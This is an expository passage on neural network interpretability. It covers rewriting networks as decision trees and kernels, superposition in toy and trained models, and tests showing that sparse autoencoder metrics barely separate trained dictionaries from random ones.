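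*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes this conversion for networks with many layers. Each hidden unit becomes a yes-or-no question about the original input, and the earlier answers determine the weights in the later questions. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) had already given an exact conversion for ReLU networks. Aytekin extends the claim to any activation function, but with a smooth one, even a single unit needs a tree with infinitely many branches.

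His first example is a small network trained to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its four hidden units use a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative values by 0.3 instead of replacing them with zero. The full tree has 16 leaves, but many of them are impossible. If x is below −1.16, for instance, there is no need to ask whether it is below 0.32. Five leaves remain:

| Range of x | What the network computes |
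|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This table is easier to understand than a list of weights. A reader can immediately see that the network has not learned the symmetry of x² and that it is badly wrong outside the training range, giving about 32 instead of 100 at x = 10. Someone who thinks explicit rules only need tidying up to be understandable could cite this example.

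Pruning the tree becomes much harder as the network grows. Aytekin notes that a first layer with 64 units implies at least 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion, before removing the impossible ones. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee treat this exponential growth as an advantage of networks, since M neurons can compactly represent a tree with 2^M leaves.

Each question is also harder to read than one in an ordinary decision tree. In the three-level digit tree, each question was about a single pixel, whereas for a first-layer unit in a digit network, the question is whether a weighted sum of 784 pixels is positive. Answering 64 such questions for one image takes about 50,000 multiplications. The reader would have to name each weighted sum, which is the original problem of naming the hidden units.

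Many of the possible branches may never matter in practice, so it is useful to count the patterns that real inputs produce. McCann did this for the small transformer he studied alongside the Pythia models. It has 104,448 parameters and two layers, each with a block of 256 ReLU neurons. It takes strings of brackets as input and outputs the nesting depth and whether the string is valid so far. Over 220,738 inputs, the first block produced 67,313 different patterns and the second produced 145,834. That is an average of 3.3 inputs per pattern in the first block and 1.5 in the second, so a list of the linear formulas is not much shorter than a list of the inputs.

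The task doesn't require this many cases. McCann's hand-written solution used 15 neurons, while the trained model used all 256 in each block. But the counts may exaggerate the difficulty, because two patterns that differ in one weakly active neuron can have almost the same linear formula, and a reader could treat them as one. The counts also cover only the ReLU blocks. The attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, are not piecewise linear, so the whole transformer has no finite exact tree of this kind.

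In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present a faster exact conversion that also covers convolutional and recurrent networks. They concede that the resulting trees are "possibly too complex to understand" and that large image networks may still be impractical to convert. They therefore use the tree to calculate how much each input contributes to the output for one decision, a region or the whole dataset. These scores come directly from the network's linear formulas, so they avoid the errors of methods that fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour. However, they acknowledge that "importance" has more than one meaning, and a score for each input doesn't describe the hidden features that produced it.

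### Clock arithmetic and waves

The best case for exact rewritings is that if a few combinations of the gradient features account for most of the kernel, those combinations might be interpretable, and nobody would need to read every feature. Lin tested this on modular addition, the clock arithmetic that Kunin and colleagues also analysed. On a 29-hour clock, 20 + 15 = 6, because 35 is 6 more than 29.

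Waves solve this problem because they wrap around too. Choose a whole number k and place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/29. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn takes care of the wrapping. To test a candidate answer q, one can calculate

cos(2πk(a + b − q)/29)

for every k from 1 to 14 and add up the results. If q is correct, every cosine is 1 and the total is 14. For each of the other 28 candidates, the total is −½. The correct answer therefore always wins by a wide margin.

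Lin's network has 512 hidden units that square their inputs, which is enough to combine the angles. If A and B are the angles for a and b, then (cos A + cos B)² contains the term 2·cos A·cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The answer requires the wave cos(A + B), and the other terms cancel across many units with different starting angles. Earlier work had established that trained networks of this kind use approximately this method, so Lin knew which features to look for.

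The network has 44,544 weights, so each output has 44,544 gradient features. Lin computed the kernel between every two of the 841 possible pairs of numbers and found the eigenvectors of the resulting table. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every pair, so it is also a feature, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the kernel it accounts for. The procedure is close to a principal component analysis of the gradient features.

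The eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 eigenvectors and again after the next 56. These numbers fit the wave solution. It has 14 frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine, which gives 28 waves that depend on *a*, 28 on *b*, 28 on *a* + *b* and 28 on *a* − *b*. Each group of 56 eigenvectors is the right size for exactly two of these sets.

Lin compared them by measuring how much of each family lies within the space spanned by each group. A score of 28 means the whole family lies within that space. The first group scored 27.54 for the waves in a, while random vectors scored 1.83, about what would be expected by chance. The second group scored 26.53 for the waves in a + b.

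The 27.54 is weak evidence of what the network learned, because the first group matched these waves before training began. Lin attributes this to how the data enter the network. In the first layer's part of the kernel, two pairs have matching gradients only if they share a number in the same position, and the untrained network treats all the numbers alike. Waves are the natural eigenvectors of a table with that symmetry. The second group is better evidence of learning, because its match with the waves in a + b was small at first and rose fastest around the time the network began to get unseen pairs right, after it had already memorized its training pairs.

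In both groups the match is between whole spaces, and when eigenvalues are nearly equal, the individual eigenvectors are as arbitrary as principal components with equal variances. One eigenvector could mix a slow wave in *a* with a fast wave in *b*. Someone who had never thought of waves would see two sudden drops in the eigenvalues and 112 lists of 841 numbers. From the drops alone, this person could infer that 112 of the 841 dimensions matter, which is useful, but not that addition on a clock is addition of angles.

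Lin also trained a one-layer transformer on the same task. The answer was less predictable here because such networks learn a few frequencies that differ from run to run. In the reported run, these were k = 1 and k = 12. The five leading eigenvectors for the output weights scored 3.97 out of 4 for their match to the waves in a + b at those frequencies, compared with 0.14 or less for random vectors. The kernel therefore reflects what this particular network learned, although Lin measured the match against frequencies that were already known.

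### Grammar in a language model

Nobody has a complete solution for a language model to compare against, so Lin used grammar for Gemma-3-270M. Lin ran the model on 1,024 short passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A program labelled each next word the model predicted for eight parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and six other properties, such as past tense. Lin computed 25 leading eigenvectors at each of the model's 18 layers and, as a baseline, 25 principal components of the activations.

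For each grammatical property, Lin used half of the passages to choose the best-matching direction and the other half to test it. The score is the chance that a random passage with the property ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The gradient kernel did better than the principal components on 13 of the 14 properties, scoring 0.994 against 0.964 for nouns and 0.799 against 0.718 for plurals. The exception was the third person, where it scored 0.841 against 0.859. Its average lead was only about 0.03, and both methods scored far above guessing.

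The interpretation also depended on labels from a grammar program, which determined which of the method's 450 candidate directions was called the noun direction. This procedure could not have identified a property that nobody had thought to label. Grammar is a favourable test, because the labels describe the next word and the gradients measure changes in the model's prediction of that word. The result might not extend to properties further from the output. Lin also notes that the findings are correlational, because the experiments did not change the model along these directions to see whether its grammar changed.

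Lin came closest to discovering features without labels by choosing some of the directions and looking at the 20 passages that scored highest on each. For one direction in layer 16, 15 of the 20 passages break off after "to", as in "started to" or "didn't want to", and the other five break off after "can", "didn't" or "didn't even". A person could suggest "a verb in its basic form comes next" from these passages without using labels. But Lin selected the directions because their top passages were especially easy to interpret, and top passages alone can mislead, as the image experiments with random directions showed. In a broader check, the best direction for infinitives, also in layer 16, scored 0.9995 on the held-out passages, but that check required the grammar program's labels for infinitives.

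## Superposition: more features than coordinates

Rewriting a network as a tree or a kernel machine does not supply names for its hidden units, and many of these units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT-2 Medium, responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "lame", and to some prepositions. Anyone with the weights can compute either unit's value on any input, but a high value doesn't indicate which of these things the input contains.

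One explanation is that a layer holds more features than it has units. Suppose its activations are a weighted sum,

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d·w_d.

Here h is the list of m activations, each f is the value of one feature (such as how strongly a text reads as French), and each column w of the matrix W is one feature's direction. The features can be complicated functions of the input, since only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. If d, the number of features, is larger than m, the layer has more features than coordinates. The network's weights give a complete rule for computing h, but they don't list W or f.

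### Rotation and overlap

Suppose a layer has two units and two features, with values f₁ and f₂, and each feature has its own unit. Rotating the feature directions by 45° changes the units' activations to (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so both units now respond to both features. The units are polysemantic only because of the choice of axes, since the feature directions are still perpendicular and rotating them back gives each feature its own unit again.

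An m-dimensional space has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if the number of features d is larger than m, some feature directions must overlap. Rotation cannot remove the overlap because it preserves inner products, so no rotation can give every feature its own unit.

Feature directions can overlap even when the layer has enough dimensions to keep them separate. For example, two directions 60° apart in a plane overlap, but a linear map can still separate them exactly. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore uses the word "superposition" only when WᵀW, the table of all inner products between directions, has no inverse, as is always the case when d is larger than m. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that every feature's direction overlap with at least one other, and that a single decoder, a rule that turns h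 back into feature values, recover all the features to a stated accuracy.

Polysemantic units can also form by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough units to give each feature its own. In these networks, random starting weights could place several features on the same unit, and training could leave them there. So a polysemantic unit is not evidence that a layer holds more features than it has units.

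### Two features on one number

The smallest example in the survey stores two features in one coordinate, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. The coordinate is 1 when only f₁ is active and −1 when only f₂ is, so a decoder can estimate f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). These estimates are wrong only when both features are active, because h is then 0, the same value as when neither is active. Both are active on 0.25% of inputs.

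The standard score for such a readout is R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. If p is the chance that a feature is active, its variance is p(1 − p) and the decoder's average squared error is p², so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.05 this is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear readout does much worse. The two features contribute equally to the variance of h, so the best linear estimate of either one has an R² of exactly 0.5, however rare they are. With p = 0.05, the best linear estimate of f₁ is 0.05 + h/2, which gives 0.55 instead of 1 when only f₁ is active and −0.45 instead of 0 when only f₂ is. Researchers often fit a linear readout to labelled examples to test whether a layer represents some property. Here the readout would score poorly even though the feature can be recovered almost perfectly.

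Sharing the coordinate also gives a lower error than using it for one feature, provided p is small enough. If h stored f₁ alone and the decoder always guessed 0 for f₂, the total squared error would average p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. Guessing the average of f₂ would be better than guessing 0, but sharing still has the lower error whenever p is below 1/3.

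### Three features in a plane

The survey's next example places three directions 120° apart in a plane: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). The two activations are then

h₁ = f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃ and h₂ = 0.866f₂ − 0.866f₃.

To decode h, we take its inner product with each direction and apply a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. If only f₁ is active, with value 1, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into exactly (1, 0, 0). The same method recovers any single active feature at any positive strength.

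If all three features have the value 1, their directions cancel and h = (0, 0). The result is the same when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart. When f₁ and f₂ are 1 and f₃ is 0, the ReLU decoder identifies the right two features but gives each a value of 0.5 instead of 1.

A decoder can correct that last mistake by assuming that the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Adding the same amount to all three features never changes h, so the activations (0.5, 0.866) could come from the feature values (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) or (3, 3, 2). But if at most two features are ever active and none is negative, only (1, 1, 0) fits.

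### The least possible overlap

For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared inner products between different directions must satisfy

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m,

where the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. To see why, consider WᵀW, which has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them can be nonzero, because W has only m rows. The squares of all the entries in the table add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m nonzero eigenvalues are all equal to d/m. That minimum is m·(d/m)² = d²/m. Subtracting d for the diagonal leaves d(d − m)/m.

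For three directions in the plane, the minimum is 3·1/2 = 1.5. These three reach it, because each of the six ordered pairs contributes (−0.5)² = 0.25.

In larger spaces, the total squared overlap can be large while each overlap is small. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the squared inner products sum to at least 90,000, but there are nearly 100 million ordered pairs, so a typical inner product can be as small as 0.03. Suppose someone reads one feature by taking an inner product with its direction while ten others are active at strength 1, with overlaps of random sign. The interference is typically about 0.09. If all the others were active, it would be about 3, three times the size of the signal.

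The bound limits how far apart the directions can be, not how accurately every decoder can read them. The three directions in the plane have a total overlap of 1.5 regardless of how many features are active, but recovery is perfect when only one is active and impossible when all three are.

### What the toy networks learned

These examples show that superposition can work, but not that training produces it. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that training can produce it, using small networks trained to compress a list of numbers and then rebuild it. Each network compresses the input x to h = Wx and rebuilds it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of learned offsets. Each number in x stands for a feature and is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is.

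One such network had five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the two directions in each pair opposite, as in h = f₁ − f₂. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

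The ReLU changes the outcome by making some overlap harmless. When two features' directions have a negative inner product and only one of the features is active, the other's reading is negative, and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a positive inner product of 0.31, so an active feature also produces false positive readings for its neighbours. The network learns a negative offset that cancels these. The offset also shrinks the genuine reading, so the network lengthens the directions to compensate.

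The researchers gave networks two features to store in one dimension. They varied the features' sparsity and relative importance, and trained ten networks at each setting. The networks either dropped the second feature, gave it the dimension to itself, or stored it in the opposite direction to the first. The outcome changed abruptly as sparsity and relative importance varied.

In a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the researchers calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied. For directions of length 1, this is 1 divided by the sum of the squared inner products of the feature's direction with every direction, including itself. A feature in an opposite pair occupies 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The fractions clustered around a few values, which corresponded to regular shapes:

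| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The researchers thought there was a good chance that this geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model. Unequal features distort the shapes, and correlations between features rearrange them. Features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room, or neighbouring ones if there isn't. If there is room for only one of two such features, a and b, the layer stores only their combination, (a + b)/√2, and drops the difference.

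Like a transformer's residual stream, the hidden layer of these networks has no built-in axes. The researchers also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which singles out the axes corresponding to individual units. They trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five units at each sparsity level and examined the best. When the features were active at least half the time, each unit represented one feature. When they were active roughly 20% to 50% of the time, three units still represented one feature each, while the other two shared three features. Below about 8%, every unit was polysemantic.

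Another set of networks computed the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 hidden units. Some units had a large weight on one feature and small weights on several others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while their weaker activations came from a mixture of features. This is another reason not to trust a name based only on a unit's strongest activations.

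Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced parts of the work. The Redwood group found that the boundaries between arrangements depended heavily on the activation function. Tom McGrath at DeepMind exactly solved the case of two features in one dimension without offsets, and found an arrangement that the original analysis had missed. When both features are important and often active, their weights can be nearly equal instead of opposite, so the coordinate responds similarly to both.

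### From toy networks to trained ones

The final read-out of a trained language model usually has far more directions, one for each vocabulary item, than coordinates, so they cannot all be perpendicular. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues used this overlap to test a toy model's prediction that loss should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the layer's width. Across open language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. The test treats each vocabulary item as a feature and examines only the final read-out, so it doesn't measure how many features the intermediate layers hold.

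A 2023 study of the Pythia language models by Gurnee and colleagues, described in the survey, provides suggestive evidence from intermediate layers. Some units in early layers responded to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases, but not to other word pairs that shared one of the compound's parts. Adding up the activations of three such units separated one compound almost perfectly from everything else observed. This is how features spread over shared units should behave. But the researchers did not try to show that the layer had more features than units, and the compound might itself be a combination of simpler features.

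*Toy Models of Superposition* also points to indirect evidence from trained networks. In InceptionV1, later layers have a larger share of polysemantic units. These layers tend to detect rarer things, and rarer features should lead to more sharing. However, rotation and accidents of training can also produce polysemantic units, and Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Superposition in intermediate layers is therefore a well-supported inference that has yet to be confirmed by observation.

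### Recovering values when the directions are known

Someone who has recorded every activation in a layer exactly still doesn't know which directions represent features, what value each feature has on a given input, or what each feature means. If the directions are known, the values are easier to find than the meanings.

With more features than coordinates, h = Wf has infinitely many solutions for f, but requiring f to be sparse can leave only one. If two different solutions each have at most k active features, subtracting one from the other gives a nontrivial combination of at most 2k feature directions that adds up to zero. If every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent, no such combination exists, so at most one solution has k or fewer active features.

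Finding that solution by trying every possible set of active features would take far too long. A faster method, basis pursuit, is to find the solution whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This recovers every sufficiently sparse f if W nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, as suitable random matrices do. The number of coordinates needed then grows roughly in proportion to k, and only logarithmically with the number of possible features.

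A fixed linear readout needs more coordinates than basis pursuit. According to the survey, Garg and colleagues proved that the number of coordinates needed to read every combination of k active features to a fixed accuracy with such a readout grows nearly as k². Doubling the number of active features would therefore nearly quadruple the number of coordinates needed, compared with about doubling it for basis pursuit.

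These guarantees don't automatically apply to trained networks. Their directions aren't random, and training may have placed some features so that they cancel, as in the plane. *Toy Models of Superposition* adds that a network layer is a much weaker decoder than basis pursuit because it has only one linear map and one activation function. It also notes that if every feature is active with the same probability, adding features increases the number active at once. The theory then allows only a fixed number of features per coordinate, which is higher when features are active less often.

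### Good readout from the wrong directions

When the directions are unknown, one has to infer them from many recorded activations. Independent component analysis cannot find them all in superposition because it returns at most as many directions as there are coordinates. The usual approach is to search for a larger dictionary of directions whose sparse combinations reproduce the activations.

A dictionary can reproduce a layer's activations exactly and still have the wrong features. Suppose a layer represents "dog" along w₁ and "poodle" along a perpendicular direction w₂, each with value 1 when present. Pictures without dogs then give the activation 0, poodles give w₁ + w₂, and other dogs give w₁. A dictionary with one entry along w₁, for dogs that aren't poodles, and another along w₁ + w₂, for poodles, also reproduces all three activations exactly.

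A search for sparse explanations would select the second dictionary, because a poodle activates one entry instead of two. Even if every entry must have length 1, the poodle's total activation falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Chanin and colleagues that works the same way. Anyone who labels the first entry "dog" from its strongest examples will wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't represent poodles as dogs. This problem can arise without superposition, since two perpendicular directions are enough, but superposition greatly increases the number of candidate directions.

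Being able to read a feature from a layer's activations also does not show that the network uses that feature. The survey reports a proof by Hänni and colleagues that, in suitable networks with random weights, a linear map can read out whether any two given features are both active. Someone could therefore detect "French and about law" in a layer's activations even if nothing later in the network depended on that combination.

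Some theorems guarantee that the true directions can be found. Liu proved that, for a particular kind of function, one can recover more directions than there are coordinates if one can choose the inputs freely and observe the output for each. A collection of recorded activations doesn't provide that access. Cui and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding such directions, and found that the best solutions recover the true features only when those features are extremely sparse.

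Even if the correct directions were found, people would still have to work out what each one represents. In a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the survey describes, people looked for a common pattern in the sentences that scored highest on different directions in the language model BERT. They found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. As with Szegedy and colleagues' images, a convincing description is therefore weak evidence that the direction is important in the model.

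The formula h = Wf is short, and finding W would largely resolve these difficulties in the toy networks, whose features the researchers chose themselves. The researchers could also remove superposition from those networks by penalizing large activations, although this increased the loss. For a trained language model, however, there is no list of true features to check a proposed W against, and nobody knows how many columns W should have.

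### Circles and curves

The formula also assumes that each feature is a single number along a single direction. The survey describes a finding by Engels and colleagues that several language models arrange the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. No single direction in that plane captures the day. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62 along Monday's direction, so a second coordinate is needed to tell them apart.

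In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the part of the activations in this plane with the corresponding part from another prompt had most of the effect of replacing all of the layer's activations. This is good evidence that the plane carries information the model can use, but not that the model calculates by moving around the circle. GPT-2 small also has clean circles for days and months, yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months.

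The circle of months might be one two-dimensional feature or twelve overlapping one-dimensional ones. Prieto and colleagues produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated features, each with its own direction, into a smaller layer. Other features may also be curved. In a counting task that Gurnee and colleagues studied in 2026, a model stored the count along a curve, and a dictionary of single directions split the curve into separate pieces.

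### Regions instead of directions

Black and colleagues question the more general idea that an activation's direction carries its meaning and its size only the intensity. If that were true, multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number should not change what they represent. But when the researchers scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. Scaling had switched some later units on or off, which changed the directions of later activations.

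They propose interpreting regions of the activation space that share an activation pattern in the later layers, so that a single linear formula covers each region. In experiments on image classifiers and language models, they report that a group of neighbouring regions can have a single meaning where a direction has several. They concede that regions are much harder to reason about than directions, and that some directions have a clear meaning. They suggest it may be enough to keep the directional view and state the range in which each direction keeps its meaning.

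The pentagon shows how superposition can create such a range. With directions of length 1 and an offset of −0.31, a feature at strength 1 gives its neighbours a reading just below zero, which the ReLU removes. At strength 2, the hidden activations point in the same direction, but the neighbours' readings rise to about 0.31, so two inactive features appear to be active.

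## Learned sparse dictionaries and the tests of their meaning

Sparse autoencoders are the networks whose dictionaries McCann moved between copies of Pythia. Researchers train them on recorded activations without labels and hope that each direction in the dictionary will stand for one thing a person can name.

### From activations to latents

Let x be a layer's activations on one input or, in a language model, at one position in a text. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates

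z = ReLU(Ax + b).

Here z lists the values of the latents, one for each dictionary entry. Each latent has its own row of weights in the matrix A and its own offset in b. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c,

where each d is one latent's direction and c is a fixed vector. Training searches for the weights, offsets and directions that make the average of

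|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

as small as possible. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, the second penalizes activity in the latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually keep each direction at length 1, because otherwise the network could escape the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions.

In a small example, the encoder and decoder both use three directions 120° apart in a plane, with no offsets, and λ is 0.1. The activations (1, 0) give the latents (1, 0, 0) and a perfect reconstruction, so the loss is 0.1. When the first two features are both 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.866) and the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The reconstruction is then (0.25, 0.433), with a squared error of 0.25 and a loss of 0.35. The directions are given in this example, but a real autoencoder has to learn them.

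Some designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK picks the largest values across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU uses a learned threshold for each latent.

All of these produce another explicit feature map, much wider than the layer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) turned the 2,304 activations of a layer in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, into 73,728 latents, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. Anyone with the model and the encoder's roughly 170 million weights can compute every latent on any text. But no term in the loss rewards latents that people can describe. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) write that such training aims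 for more directions than dimensions, little overlap between directions, and few active at once. They argue that these conditions may be necessary for a readable dictionary but are not sufficient, and that researchers have assumed, without establishing it, that the directions match human concepts.

### Adding the names

Researchers name the latents afterwards, usually from the inputs on which each latent is most active. People can read those inputs themselves, but 73,728 latents are too many to cover by hand, so researchers mostly have a language model read the inputs and write the descriptions. According to Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the usual check goes back to work by Bills and colleagues in 2023. A language model given only the description predicts how active the latent will be on various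 texts, and the automated interpretability score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

Predicting exact strengths is expensive, so many researchers now ask for a yes or no. Korznikov and colleagues did it in three steps:

1. They collected up to 15 of the texts that activated a latent most strongly and had GPT-4o-mini write a short description, such as "sentiment terms".
2. They assembled 100 test texts, 50 that activated the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that didn't.
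3. They gave a separate GPT-4o-mini the description and had it predict, for each test text, whether the latent was active.

The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. They repeated the test for 200 random latents per dictionary and averaged the scores.

The method comes close to testing whether a description lets a reader predict a feature's value on new inputs, but it is more lenient in two respects. It ignores how strongly the latent activates, and half of its test texts activate the latent, a far higher share than in ordinary text. Suppose a latent is active on one text in a thousand, and its description leads to the right answer on 90% of active texts and 90% of inactive ones. The score is 0.9. But if someone used the description to find active texts in an ordinary collection, fewer than 1% of the texts they picked would be active, because mistakes on inactive texts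 would far outnumber correct finds.

### Dictionaries for networks that learned nothing

If a high score showed that a dictionary had found concepts the network learned, dictionaries trained on a network that has learned nothing should score lower. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on each normal model and on several versions of it with random weights. In one version, they replaced the entries of every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. A third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, even if it had occurred before.

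Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each dictionary. In the main test, some tokens in each text were marked, and Llama judged from the description whether the right ones had been marked. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The trained networks had a clearer advantage among the smallest models, as Bricken and colleagues had also found in an earlier study of one-layer transformers.

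A random network can produce readable latents because it preserves much of the structure of its input. If the input is a sparse combination of feature directions, x = Wf, multiplying it by a random matrix R gives (RW)f, which is the same sparse combination along new directions. Heap and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause and also found signs that random layers can make activations sparser. In layer 12 of a randomized Pythia, one latent was active on the word "small" in texts about small dogs and about choosing the "small" version of something. Its description mentions adjectives of size, which is reasonable and would help a reader predict the latent well, even though the network never learned anything about size.

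The researchers measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, to look for a difference that didn't show in the scores. They used entropy, which is 0 bits for a latent that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, which shows that an average score can hide a real difference. Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, since the control's latents also had high entropy but poor descriptions.

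In some of the published examples, the describing model also missed a simple description. In a fully randomized Pythia, one latent's strongest activations were all on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The describing model wrote that the latent responded to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. In an untrained model, another latent responded to "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, training equipment and running shoes. Its description mentions people who train others, which fits only the tennis coaches.

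### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries on artificial activations whose true features they knew. For the features, they drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and they made each activation vector a sum of about 20 of them. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

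When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a design called Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which the researchers attribute to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input.

They then made some features much more common than others, which is closer to what researchers see in real dictionaries. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features made up about 55% of all feature occurrences, so a dictionary could explain much of the variance while recovering few of the less common features.

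The first result needs a different explanation, since no feature was more common than another. A large dictionary can reconstruct vectors well even if its directions are arbitrary. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector, so subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Doing this 20 times, each time on what remains, would remove roughly nine-tenths of the original squared length. The directions used would depend on the random draw and would not correspond to anything in the process that generated the data.

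The features in this test were independent of one another, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. TopK's success shows that recovery is possible under favourable conditions. But explained variance was about the same for all four designs when some features were rarer than others, so nobody working with real activations can check which of the four outcomes they have.

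### Partly random dictionaries

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with ones they had prevented from learning fully. They built three such baselines:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

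They ran four tests, the first two of which were explained variance and the automated interpretability score. For the third, sparse probing, they took a labelled property such as the language of a text, picked the latent whose activity differs most between texts with and without that property, and measured how accurately it predicts the label. For the fourth, causal editing, they started from a statement such as "Paris is in France" and copied selected latent values from "Tokyo" into "Paris". After the edit, the model should output that Paris is in Japan, but its outputs about other facts, such as that people there speak French, should not change.

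| Test | Fully trained | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures are strong evidence that the tests can't certify a dictionary. They are weaker evidence that a random dictionary is as good as a trained one, because the closest scores for reconstruction, interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen version, which still learns a lot. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37° from its starting point. A direction that turns this far can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction that was initially perpendicular to it, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

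The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on three of the tests. They explained about 60% of the variance, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. They scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on causal editing, which averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others unchanged. An edit that did nothing would presumably score about 0.5.

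Sparse probing is the exception. With 225 latents active, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained dictionary, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues think the size of the dictionary can inflate this score, since some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a given property by chance. As in Lin's experiment with grammar, the researchers use the labels both to choose the direction and to name it.

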